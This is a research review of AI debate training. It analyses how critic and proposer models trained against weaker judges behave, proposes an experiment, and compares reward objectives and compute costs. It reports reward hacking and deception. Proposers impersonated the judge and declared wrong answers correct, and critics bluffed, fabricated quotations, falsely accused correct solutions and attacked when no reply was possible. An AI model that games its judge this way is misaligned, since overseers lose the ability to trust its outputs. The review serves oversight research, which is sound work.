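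*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), updated in June, added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight cases. One of the new gains is doubtful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 when the proposer also defended it, and 0.746 with debate, so debate only undid the harm from the proposer's defense. The gain for the larger Qwen pair is better supported, since the judge scored 0.690 with debate and 0.641 with the answer alone.

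The update also gives reason to doubt that even the successful judges check carefully. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it labels correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that gap is expected, because critics tend to err on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is largely accepting what the critic says without checking it. The high checking rates in the May paper are compatible with this, because they cover only the verdicts that judges got right.

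A commenter on the update objected that a critic who may agree is closer to an assistant for the grader than to an opponent in a debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial. When a critic may agree, its disagreement is evidence against the answer, and rejecting an answer if any of ten critics disagrees would be much like the proof checking described above. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critic not to concede, so its judge could use only the content of each critique. The difference may also explain why rebuttals helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's problem sets but added nothing in the May paper, since a proposer has more need to reply to a critic that must attack even correct answers.

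Both conditions are hard to meet for a refutation as rare as R. A critic that finds R once in 100 tries has almost no advantage over the judge in a single debate. Sampling 100 critiques would give the critic an advantage, provided the judge could pick out R from the other 99, many of which would be worded just as confidently.

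## Debaters trained on single-sample rewards: what their critics learned

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes which critiques a model writes. A few groups have trained debaters this way, and all scored each argument separately. None measured how many different refutations their critics kept, but they described what the critics learned to write.

### An early result with little refutation

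Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories, with each debater defending an assigned answer. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read the stories. Whenever the debater in training had a turn, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both, so two turns produced four complete debates. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in that debater across the debates that followed it. Training made the speech with the higher reward in each pair more likely.

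The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but it didn't rise when the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. Still, refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The clearest change was that trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Pairs are also very small groups, so a refutation with a probability of 1% appears in only 2% of them.

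### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in which the proposer chose its own answer. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, with a different prompt for each. The judge was a frozen, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition, and the researchers used the reference answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

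Both debaters reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the solution and the critique. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random. It sampled the earlier turns once, then sampled several responses at the chosen turn and continued each one to a verdict. The model was trained only on those responses. When the program picked the critic's turn, several critiques attacked the same answer, so any difference between their scores came from the critiques or from noise in the judging. A set-level objective needs this kind of group, so testing one would require changing only how the advantages are calculated.

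When the program chose to branch at the proposer's turn, it sampled several solutions but only one critique of each. To score each solution by the strongest of several critiques, as in best-of-n debate, it would also have to branch at the critic's turn.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

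Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, which is a modest gain. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only one run with true answers, compared with three runs without a critic and four with a critic.

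The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. By 60% of the way through training, the proposer was impersonating the judge or an opponent in almost all of its solutions. One solution gave 128 for a counting problem whose answer is 704 and included the comment "Correct. Easy win." With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

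### Skipped steps and quibbles

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. It developed the same habits when prompted to find the strongest evidence against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues describe two main strategies the critic used. It pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority.

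The eight-vote reward helps explain why the quibbles lasted. A quibble that wins one of the eight votes earns 0.125, while a concession that wins none earns zero, so training favours the quibble even though both lose the debate. Max@k would favour it too if no other critique in the group scored higher. Rewarding only majority wins would remove this incentive but also discard the graded scores that can separate M from R.

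Pointing to a skipped step is often closer to M than to R. The flaw is real, but the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer.

The critic could still write decisive refutations late in training. In one example from 65% of the way through, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It assumed a certain boundary value was attainable and got about 15.86. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value a cubic that must have three positive roots has only one real root. This is correct, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic found the flaw without calculating the right answer, and the judge agreed with it after a long check. But Kenton and colleagues chose this example to illustrate an effective critique, so we can't infer from it how common such critiques were.

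### Bluffs and word limits

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic made up quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem and emphasised its claims with bold text and capital letters. Its valid critiques mostly caught copying mistakes. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge, although the proposer adopted some of the critic's aggressive style.

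In early runs without word limits, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate, even with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues add in their summary of the work that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. They now think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

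They also recognise that a word limit can exclude a good critique. This matters especially for R, because explaining a subtle error usually takes more words than complaining about a missing step. A limit could therefore keep the judge reliable but make the decisive refutation harder to use.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't have to be honest, because a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The comparison works as long as the judge usually rejects false accusations. But if bluffs defeat correct and flawed answers equally often, the proposer gains nothing by being right. A critic that can win by bluffing also has little reason to learn R.

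Bluffs may also be easier to learn. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, training on true answers generalised much worse to new problems. Training on the judge's verdicts without a critic had a smaller drop in generalisation, which suggests that methods of persuading the judge transfer more easily than mathematical skill. The same probably applies to critics, because a confident tone can earn reward on thousands of answers and R refutes only one.

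### Knowing an answer is wrong without being able to show it

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers, to see whether the critic could do better than it had in debate. They froze the proposer and tried two rewards. The first was for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, which the critic learned to do reasonably well. The second was for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which the critic learned slowly.

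The gap between these two results is relevant to R. A model can classify an answer with a single word, and it can learn to do this from general signs of error. To convince the judge that an answer is wrong, it has to give an explanation that the judge accepts, and such explanations may be rare. Kenton and colleagues suggest instead that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge stuck to its first impression. Their second reward also required the critic to defend correct answers, which a critic doesn't have to do in a normal debate.

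A small follow-up experiment could help separate these explanations. A researcher could take wrong answers that the critic classifies correctly, sample perhaps 64 critiques of each, and have the judge score them in fresh votes. If a few critiques reliably win while most lose, the judge can recognise a refutation that the critic rarely writes. If none wins, the judge may be unable to recognise a refutation, or the critic may write one too rarely for it to appear in the sample.

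### Did the critics narrow?

Some of the evidence fits the worry about narrowing. Concessions became rare, two strategies came to dominate, and the critic stopped improving after about a quarter of training. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through. Kenton and colleagues measured the critic's improvement by matching debaters from slightly different stages of training against one another.

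A critic with only two strategies may still be able to produce many refutations. "You didn't justify this step" can refer to a different step in each solution, or to several steps in the same one. Kenton and colleagues based their descriptions on a partly automated reading of transcripts and didn't count the distinct critiques of a fixed answer before and after training. Both of the critic's standard prompts asked for a single decisive error, and the word limits discouraged it from listing several. The critic may therefore have been able to produce more refutations than it wrote.

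The plateau is equally hard to interpret. The critic might have lost R, never sampled it, or found it and failed to convince the judge. It might also have run out of useful refutations as the proposer's answers improved.

### Harsher critics, better proposers

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, got a less encouraging result for the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to the harder MATH problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Proposers trained through debate became more accurate than those trained with the judge alone, though less accurate than those trained on the true answers. But in the four-turn version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

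The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn debates, it often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues attribute this behavior to the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. The same pattern appeared more slowly when the judge was another copy of the Qwen model.

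Proposers improved even though the judge got worse, because training compares solutions to the same problem and needs only a difference in how often the judge accepts correct and flawed ones. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of flawed ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. The signal disappears only when false accusations persuade the judge to reject both kinds equally often.

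Their grouping method may have made it harder for the critic to learn from good critiques. They ran eight complete debates per problem, each with its own solution, and compared each critic's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose half the solutions are flawed, and the judge rejects 80% of flawed solutions and 20% of correct ones whatever the critic writes. Critics then get an average advantage of about 0.3 on flawed solutions and about −0.3 on correct ones. This adds noise to the gradient without biasing its average, and comparing critiques of the same solution would remove that noise.

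These curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for training without a critic. They also limited each response to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened the debaters. The experiments differ in models, problems and response limits, so we can't attribute the harsher critics to any single cause.

### When a program checks the critique

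*RLAC* (2025) removes most of the reward for bluffing. The critic names one specific way an answer might fail, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside checker tests whether the answer fails in that way. The critic earns a reward only if the answer does, and the proposer earns one only if it doesn't.

In the biography experiments, RLAC sampled ten biographies per person and four challenges to each. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLAC wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks. A smaller model trained on random verdicts instead of the checker's ended up slightly less accurate than before training, so the method depends on a reliable checker.

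They also tested a frozen critic, which doesn't learn. On programming tasks, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the proposer learned to avoid them. The proposer's final pass@1 was 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one.

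The critic was frozen, so its repetition must have come from changes in the programs it was criticising. If the proposer's answers change during training, a critic may write different critiques even if its own policy hasn't changed, so a fair test of narrowing has to use the same answers throughout.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether training the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, which agrees with RLAC. But Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a frozen critic may do better than a trained one.

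RLAC still scores each challenge separately. If all four challenges to a biography identify the same false date, all four count as successes. A critic that always finds the easiest error therefore scores as well as one that can find several, at least until the proposer stops making that error.

### No direct test yet

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a debater or critic on pass@k, max@k or a reward for varied critiques. Several come close by sampling groups of critiques or comparing models with one another.

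*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several critiques of each answer, but scores each one by how often it leads to a better revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewards based only on revisions can make a critic too cautious, so it encourages the other model to keep its answer. The debate critics had the opposite habit of attacking everything, which suggests that the choice of reward strongly shapes what critics learn.

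In *MADA-RL* (2026), a critic gets a higher advantage for being right on problems where the answering models usually fail. The reward compares the critic with other models by subtracting the same amount for every response to a given problem, so it does not favor a rare correct response over a common one.

The closest match is *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model without true answers, using the majority answer among its own samples as the label. The same model acts as both solver and verifier, but only the solver trains on pass@k, while the verifier receives an ordinary reward for each response.

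Their results suggest that pass@k rewards may work poorly with an unreliable judge. With labels from majority votes, the rewards only partly prevented the drop in pass@k scores that ordinary training causes, and performance still declined over time. The standard deviation of response lengths fell to between 400 and 650 tokens, but stayed between 800 and 1,500 with true labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to hard problems, which pass@k rewards emphasise and whose labels are the most likely to be wrong. The same problem could arise in debate with correct answers that the critic rarely beats.

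To fix this, the researchers use the verifier to choose the label when the solver's answers disagree, and skip the problem if no answer passes. They reward unusually short or long solutions only when the answers largely agree. This raised pass@16 by an average of 18.7 points over the standard method without labels. A debate trainer could similarly reserve set-level rewards for answers on which the judge is reliable. But length would be a poor measure of variety there, because critics already exploit the judge with long critiques.

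### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure whether a critic keeps producing refutations of known flaws as it trains. Programming is a good place to start, because a critic can name an input and a computer can check whether the program fails on it. *ATGen* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning works for the similar task of writing tests that expose bugs. Its 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 16% for an earlier method.

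The researchers would plant two bugs in each of several hundred correct programs. The untrained critic should find the first bug often, as with M, and the second in about 1% of its critiques, as with R. They would train the critic on programs with both bugs, then test it on copies in which they had repaired the common one. Those copies resemble the programs of a proposer that has learned to avoid the common bug, so the critic can win honestly only by finding the rare one. The researchers would also need correct programs to measure false accusations.

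The researchers would sample 256 critiques of each test program before training and at regular intervals afterward. A refutation can be missing from one sample even if the critic can still produce it. If R's probability stays at 1%, about 8% of 256-critique samples will lack it, and at 0.3%, 46% will. The researchers should therefore draw a second sample from the untrained critic and compare later losses of R with the difference between those two samples. The second sample also guards against selecting programs on which the critic was just lucky the first time. With 200 programs and a true rate of 1%, they would expect 512 refutations in each round, enough to detect a large decline.

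All versions of the critic would start from the same model and train on the same programs, with groups of eight critiques, the same number of judge votes and the same limits on how far each update can move the model. Only the advantage formula would differ. Each program should appear in at least 40 groups so that the critic will probably sample R at least once.

| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
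| Mean reward, pass@k, MaxPO and coverage | Measure the effect of the objective |
| Coverage with correct or random clusters | Separate the effect of sorting from that of changing the weights |
| Rewards from a program or from a judge | Separate lost refutations from those the judge rejects |
| Trained critic or frozen critic | Check whether training helps at all |

To measure coverage without using a language model to sort the critiques, the researchers could run each failing input on copies of the program, each with a different bug repaired, and see which repair fixes the failure. They could then split the credit for finding a bug among all the critiques that found it, as *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* does for repeated diagnoses.

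Using the same learning rate for every objective wouldn't make the comparison fair. In the earlier group with one R, six Ms and one G, the advantages under mean reward are typically about 1.7 times as large as under MaxPO with k = 4. A critic that learns more slowly may keep R simply because it has changed less. The researchers should tune each learning rate with the same effort and compare R's frequency both at equal win rates and after equal numbers of steps. They would also need several runs of each version, because differences between random seeds can be as large as the effects they are looking for.

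If the earlier calculations apply to real critics, mean reward should make the rare refutation less common when the judge accepts both bugs. Pass@k should slow this loss without reversing it, and coverage should make the rare refutation more common. These predictions could easily be wrong, because finding rare bugs in one program may teach the critic to find them in others, so even mean reward could preserve or strengthen the rare refutation.

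The second stage would also train the proposer, while the researchers kept testing the critic on the original programs. This would show whether a critic that keeps rare refutations leads to better answers. If the proposer's accuracy didn't improve, the extra refutations might still be too rare to affect its reward, or they might concern mistakes the proposer no longer makes.

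## Variance and computing costs compared

All the objectives can use the same eight critiques of an answer. They differ in how much noise they add when turning verdicts into credit and in how many extra model calls they need.

### The objectives side by side

The table assumes groups of eight samples from a critic that uses M 90% of the time, G 9% and R 1%, with k = 4 for objectives that have a k. The judge accepts both M and R, except in the MaxPO row, where it scores M 0.6 and R 1. Every objective makes R more likely when a group has one R and seven Gs, so the table shows two harder groups.

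| Objective | What earns credit | R missing: seven Ms, one G | R outnumbered: one R, six Ms, one G | Extra models | Smallest group | Evidence on variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Beating the group's average | R falls | R falls | None | 2 | Standard theory |
| Pass@k (PKPO) | Winning when few others win | No change | No change | None | 2 | Measured on a one-parameter problem |
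| MaxPO | Raising the group's best score | No change | R rises | None, but graded scores take several votes | 3 | Measured on bandits, estimated for a language model |
| Polychromic | Belonging to a successful and varied set | R rises slightly | R rises | A sorter | 3 | A warning without a measurement |
| Rarity weights | Winning in an uncommon way | R falls | R falls, unless the winners' weights are rescaled | A sorter | 4 | An argument that the weights are bounded |
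| ROSA | Persuading a judge that no other critique persuaded | No change | R rises if some judge accepts only R | Several judges | 2 | An analysis of the optimum, without a measurement |

Under their formulas, MaxPO needs at least k + 1 responses per group, and rarity weights can favour R over M only when a group contains at least two Ms, an R and a loss. Groups this small would rarely contain R, so in practice the budget sets the group size.

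### One winner among eight

The objectives differ in variance mostly because they divide credit within a group differently. Suppose only R can persuade the judge, and a group contains one R and seven Gs.

With mean reward and a leave-one-out baseline, each critique's credit is its score minus the average score of the other seven. R gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each G gets 0 − 1/7 = −1/7. With pass@8 and a leave-one-out maximum, each critique's credit is the amount the group's best score would drop without it. R gets 1 because removing it lowers the best score from 1 to 0, and each G gets 0 because removing it changes nothing. With a shared advantage, all eight critiques get the group's score minus a baseline, here the average pass@8. When R's probability is 1%, that average is 0.077, so each critique gets about 0.92.

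| Rule | Credit for R | Credit for each G | Sum of squared credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, leave-one-out average | 1 | −1/7 | 1.14 |
| Pass@8, leave-one-out maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass@8, shared advantage | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.8 |

The sum of squares is a rough guide to variance if the critiques push the model's parameters in unrelated directions. The two pass@8 rules have the same average gradient, but over many groups the shared advantage has about 7.6 times the variance, so it needs about 7.6 times as many groups to estimate the gradient equally well.

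Hamid and colleagues use shared advantages and warn that their estimates could have high variance in other settings. Averaging over all the sets that contain a response, as the later language-model version does, removes most of this problem. In the group above, R's credit and each G's are then in the ratio 1 to −1/7, as under mean reward, and MaxPO gives exactly these values for every k from 2 to 7. Any rule that treats the seven Gs alike and whose credits sum to zero must produce this ratio. These objectives therefore differ only in the size of the update when R is the only winner, but their directions differ once M also wins.

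### When k is as large as the group

Pass@k estimates also get noisier as k approaches the group size. Dividing the expected sum of squared credits by the squared slope of pass@k gives the noise relative to the size of the average gradient. With eight responses and a leave-one-out maximum, raising k from 4 to 8 increases this ratio by 6% when the success rate is 1%, by 82% when it is 10%, and nearly 47-fold when it is 50%.

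Walder and Karkhanis tested this case with an earlier method by Yunhao Tang and colleagues, which trains directly on pass@16 by treating all 16 responses to a problem as one set. With the same number of samples, it still scored lower on pass@16 than PKPO with k = 8, by 3.6 points for Gemma2-9B on MATH and 3.3 for Llama3.1-8B. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Gemma2-9B solved 22% of the training set at least once with Tang's method and 84% with PKPO.

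Walder and Karkhanis presume variance is the reason. That seems plausible for MATH, but less so for puzzles the model almost never solves. At a success rate of 1%, the same calculation gives only about 12% more noise for k = 16 than for k = 8. The larger k may have hurt more once the model began to solve a puzzle, when the pass@16 gradient becomes small and noisy. Baselines also matter for ordinary training, since Walder and Karkhanis's runs with k = 1 diverged without the leave-one-out average.

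### Groups without a signal

If only R can win, about 92% of groups of eight contain no winner, and those groups provide no useful training signal under any of the objectives. The objectives differ much more once M reaches 90% and also wins.

| Objective | Groups with no signal | Share of the other groups that contain R |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward or rarity weights, win or loss | 47% | 7% |
| Mean reward, graded scores | 43% | 14% |
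| Polychromic, sets of four | 43% | 14% |
| PKPO, k = 4 | 97% | 5% |
| MaxPO, k = 4, graded scores | 92% | 96% |
| ROSA, one judge who accepts only M and one who accepts only R | 93% | over 99% |

A high share of silent groups is therefore not always wasteful. Nearly all the groups that MaxPO learns from contain R. PKPO has even more silent groups, and they include most of the groups that contain R, because PKPO learns only from groups with at least three losses. Training on mean reward uses about half the groups, and mostly teaches the policy to prefer M to G.

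Silent groups still take as much compute to generate and judge as other groups. The softmax version of ROSA from GX-Chen and colleagues produces silent groups less often, but it would also give some credit to common critiques that get none under the maximum.

### Why the published figures don't give a ranking

Walder and Karkhanis measured variance for a policy with a single adjustable parameter, using 10,000 gradient estimates for each method and k = 4. The leave-one-out maximum averaged over all subsets gave the lowest variance, lower than their other baseline, which is close to MaxPO's centred form. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* found the reverse on bandit problems, where centring reduced variance.

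Both results can be right. The credits in a group determine how strongly each response updates the model, but the noise also depends on whether those updates reinforce or cancel one another. The updates all lie along the same line when the model has one parameter, but they can point in thousands of directions in a large model.

An estimator's scale also affects its variance. With n = 8 and k = 4, for example, Chen and colleagues' pass@k advantages are exactly half of MaxPO's before they divide by the standard deviation, so their raw variance would be a quarter as large from the difference in scale alone. A fair comparison would divide each estimator's variance by the squared size of its average gradient.

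MaxPO's 77.4% variance reduction relative to PKPO isn't distorted by differences in scale, because both methods estimate the same gradient. But it can't be compared with a figure from a one-parameter problem, and it is not evidence of how MaxPO compares with mean reward. To rank the objectives for debate, researchers would have to freeze one critic, sample many groups from it, and apply every formula to those same groups. They could then compute the gradients for each formula without generating more samples.

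### Counting the calls

The reward formulas require very little computation. For n critiques, PKPO's computation grows as n log n and MaxPO's as n². With eight critiques, either formula takes dozens of basic operations, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 16 billion to produce a single token.

Generation and judging take far more compute. Kenton and colleagues used eight judge votes per debate. At that rate, an answer with eight critiques takes 64 judge calls. Branching at more than one turn multiplies that number. The table assumes eight responses at each branching turn and eight votes per finished debate.

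| Where the debate branches | Debater calls | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Critique only | 9 | 64 |
| Solution only, with one critique each | 16 | 64 |
| Solution and critique | 72 | 512 |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | 584 | 4,096 |

Kenton and colleagues avoid the larger trees by branching at one randomly chosen turn. But a larger tree wastes less computation than its total suggests, because a trainer can use every response in it. A tree that branches at the solution and the critique takes exactly as much computation as eight separate problems that branch only at the critique. With the tree, the trainer can score each solution against eight critiques, while the separate problems cover more kinds of mistake.

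In Arcadia Alignment's nested debates, the 52,500 debater calls per problem cost about $500, while judging added only about $3 because the judge produced a single token per debate. Judging would cost far more if the judge reasoned in writing. If each vote cost about one cent, as a debater call does, eight votes on each of the 50,000 finished debates would cost around $4,000. Even at a tenth of that price, judging would cost nearly as much as generating the debates.

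Besides generating and scoring responses, reinforcement learning takes compute to update the model. Walder and Karkhanis report a combined time for all three of about four hours per 1,000 training steps, or 14 seconds per step, for a 2-billion-parameter model on a 128-chip system. A breakdown measured on mathematics would not carry over to debate, because a program checks a mathematical answer almost instantly, while 64 judge calls may take longer than writing eight short critiques. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's visible responses started at about 3,000 words and shrank to 500. At those lengths, 64 votes would total 32,000 to 192,000 words, compared with 800 words for eight critiques at the 100-word limit. The critic's hidden reasoning would narrow this gap, and the judge, a smaller model, needs less compute per word.

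Debate training also needed more steps than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value to keep training stable for both roles, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Using separate models for the two roles would stop them from interfering with each other but would double the memory needed for weights.

### Sorters and extra judges

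Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting adds computation but don't measure how much. Their main description has one sorting query per problem, while their appendix lists three prompts, one to group the solutions and two to convert the result into labels. The grouping prompt takes the most computation because it includes all eight solutions in full. At their limits of 4,096 and 20,480 tokens per solution, the sorter could have to process up to about 33,000 or 164,000 tokens, and it is several times larger than the model being trained.

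Sorting critiques should take much less compute. Eight 100-word critiques total 800 words, plus the answer they discuss, and even three sorting calls are few compared with 64 judge calls. The main risk of using a sorter in debate is poor sorting rather than the added compute.

The number of calls ROSA makes depends on how many votes each judge needs on each critique. For eight critiques, four judges with eight votes each would take 256 calls. Eight different judges with one vote each would take only 64, the same as one judge with eight votes. But a single vote is a noisy sample of what a judge would usually decide, so a critique could get credit by luck for being the only one to persuade a judge.

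A trainer could also save votes by giving each critique one vote and giving seven more only to those that win it. Early in training, when 90% of critiques are Gs that never win, screening 32 critiques this way would take about 46 judge calls on average. Judging all 32 fully would take 256, and judging only eight fully would take 64. Screening would also change the reward. R would always pass, but M would often lose the first vote, so its average score would fall from 0.6 to 0.39. This change favours R, but screening would also penalise a good refutation that the judge accepts only some of the time. These figures are calculated and depend on G never winning.

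### Spending the same budget in different ways

With a fixed amount of compute, a trainer could sample more critiques per answer under mean reward, apply a set-level objective to the existing critiques, or sample critiques for more answers. The best choice depends on why R is rare.

If only R can win, doubling the group from eight samples to 16 raises the chance of seeing R from 7.7% to 14.9% and roughly halves the relative variance, but doubles the number of critiques and judge calls. Applying pass@8 to the original eight samples requires no extra critiques or judge calls and makes the average gradient 7.46 times as large. The noise grows by almost the same factor, so pass@8 gives R more weight without making the gradient estimate more reliable.

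If M dominates, even the exact mean-reward gradient lowers R's probability, so a larger group only estimates the wrong direction more accurately. MaxPO with graded scores, or coverage with a sorter, can reverse that direction using the same critiques.

Spreading critiques over more answers looks better if the critic is learning a general skill that carries over between answers, such as testing edge cases, and worse if each flaw requires its own insight. Suppose the budget allows 320 critiques, and each critique has a 1% chance of producing its answer's R. Forty answers with eight critiques each and ten answers with 32 each would both yield 3.2 Rs on average, counting repeats. The first plan finds an R for about 3.1 different answers and the second for about 2.8, but the chance of finding any particular answer's R is only 7.7% in the first plan, compared with 27.5% in the second. The first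 plan also needs 30 more solutions.

Researchers have run only some of these comparisons, all outside debate. Walder and Karkhanis compared mean reward with several values of k using 16 samples per problem. However, they trained the ARC-AGI-1 models until progress stopped, so those runs had different numbers of steps. Hamid and colleagues gave every method 136 attempts per round of data collection. Hu and colleagues compared rarity weights with GRPO but didn't count the sorter's computation. Yue and colleagues found that larger groups helped only a little under ordinary training.

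Kenton and colleagues ran one comparison with a matched judging budget. They tested a judge that chose between two solutions, and gave the ordinary baseline seven votes instead of eight so that both methods used the same number of judgements. The model learned to exploit the pairwise judge faster than the baseline's judge. Their main comparison, between training with and without a critic, wasn't matched in this way, since debate used extra generation and more steps. Training the baseline for longer wouldn't have closed the gap, because its accuracy was already falling, but they could have used the extra compute for a stronger judge.

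No published experiment appears to compare more samples, a set-level objective and more prompts at the same total compute. For a critic, that total should include every judge vote and sorting call. If a method needs 25 votes per critique to separate R from M, it has to beat mean reward with about three times as many critiques at eight votes each, since both use about the same number of votes.
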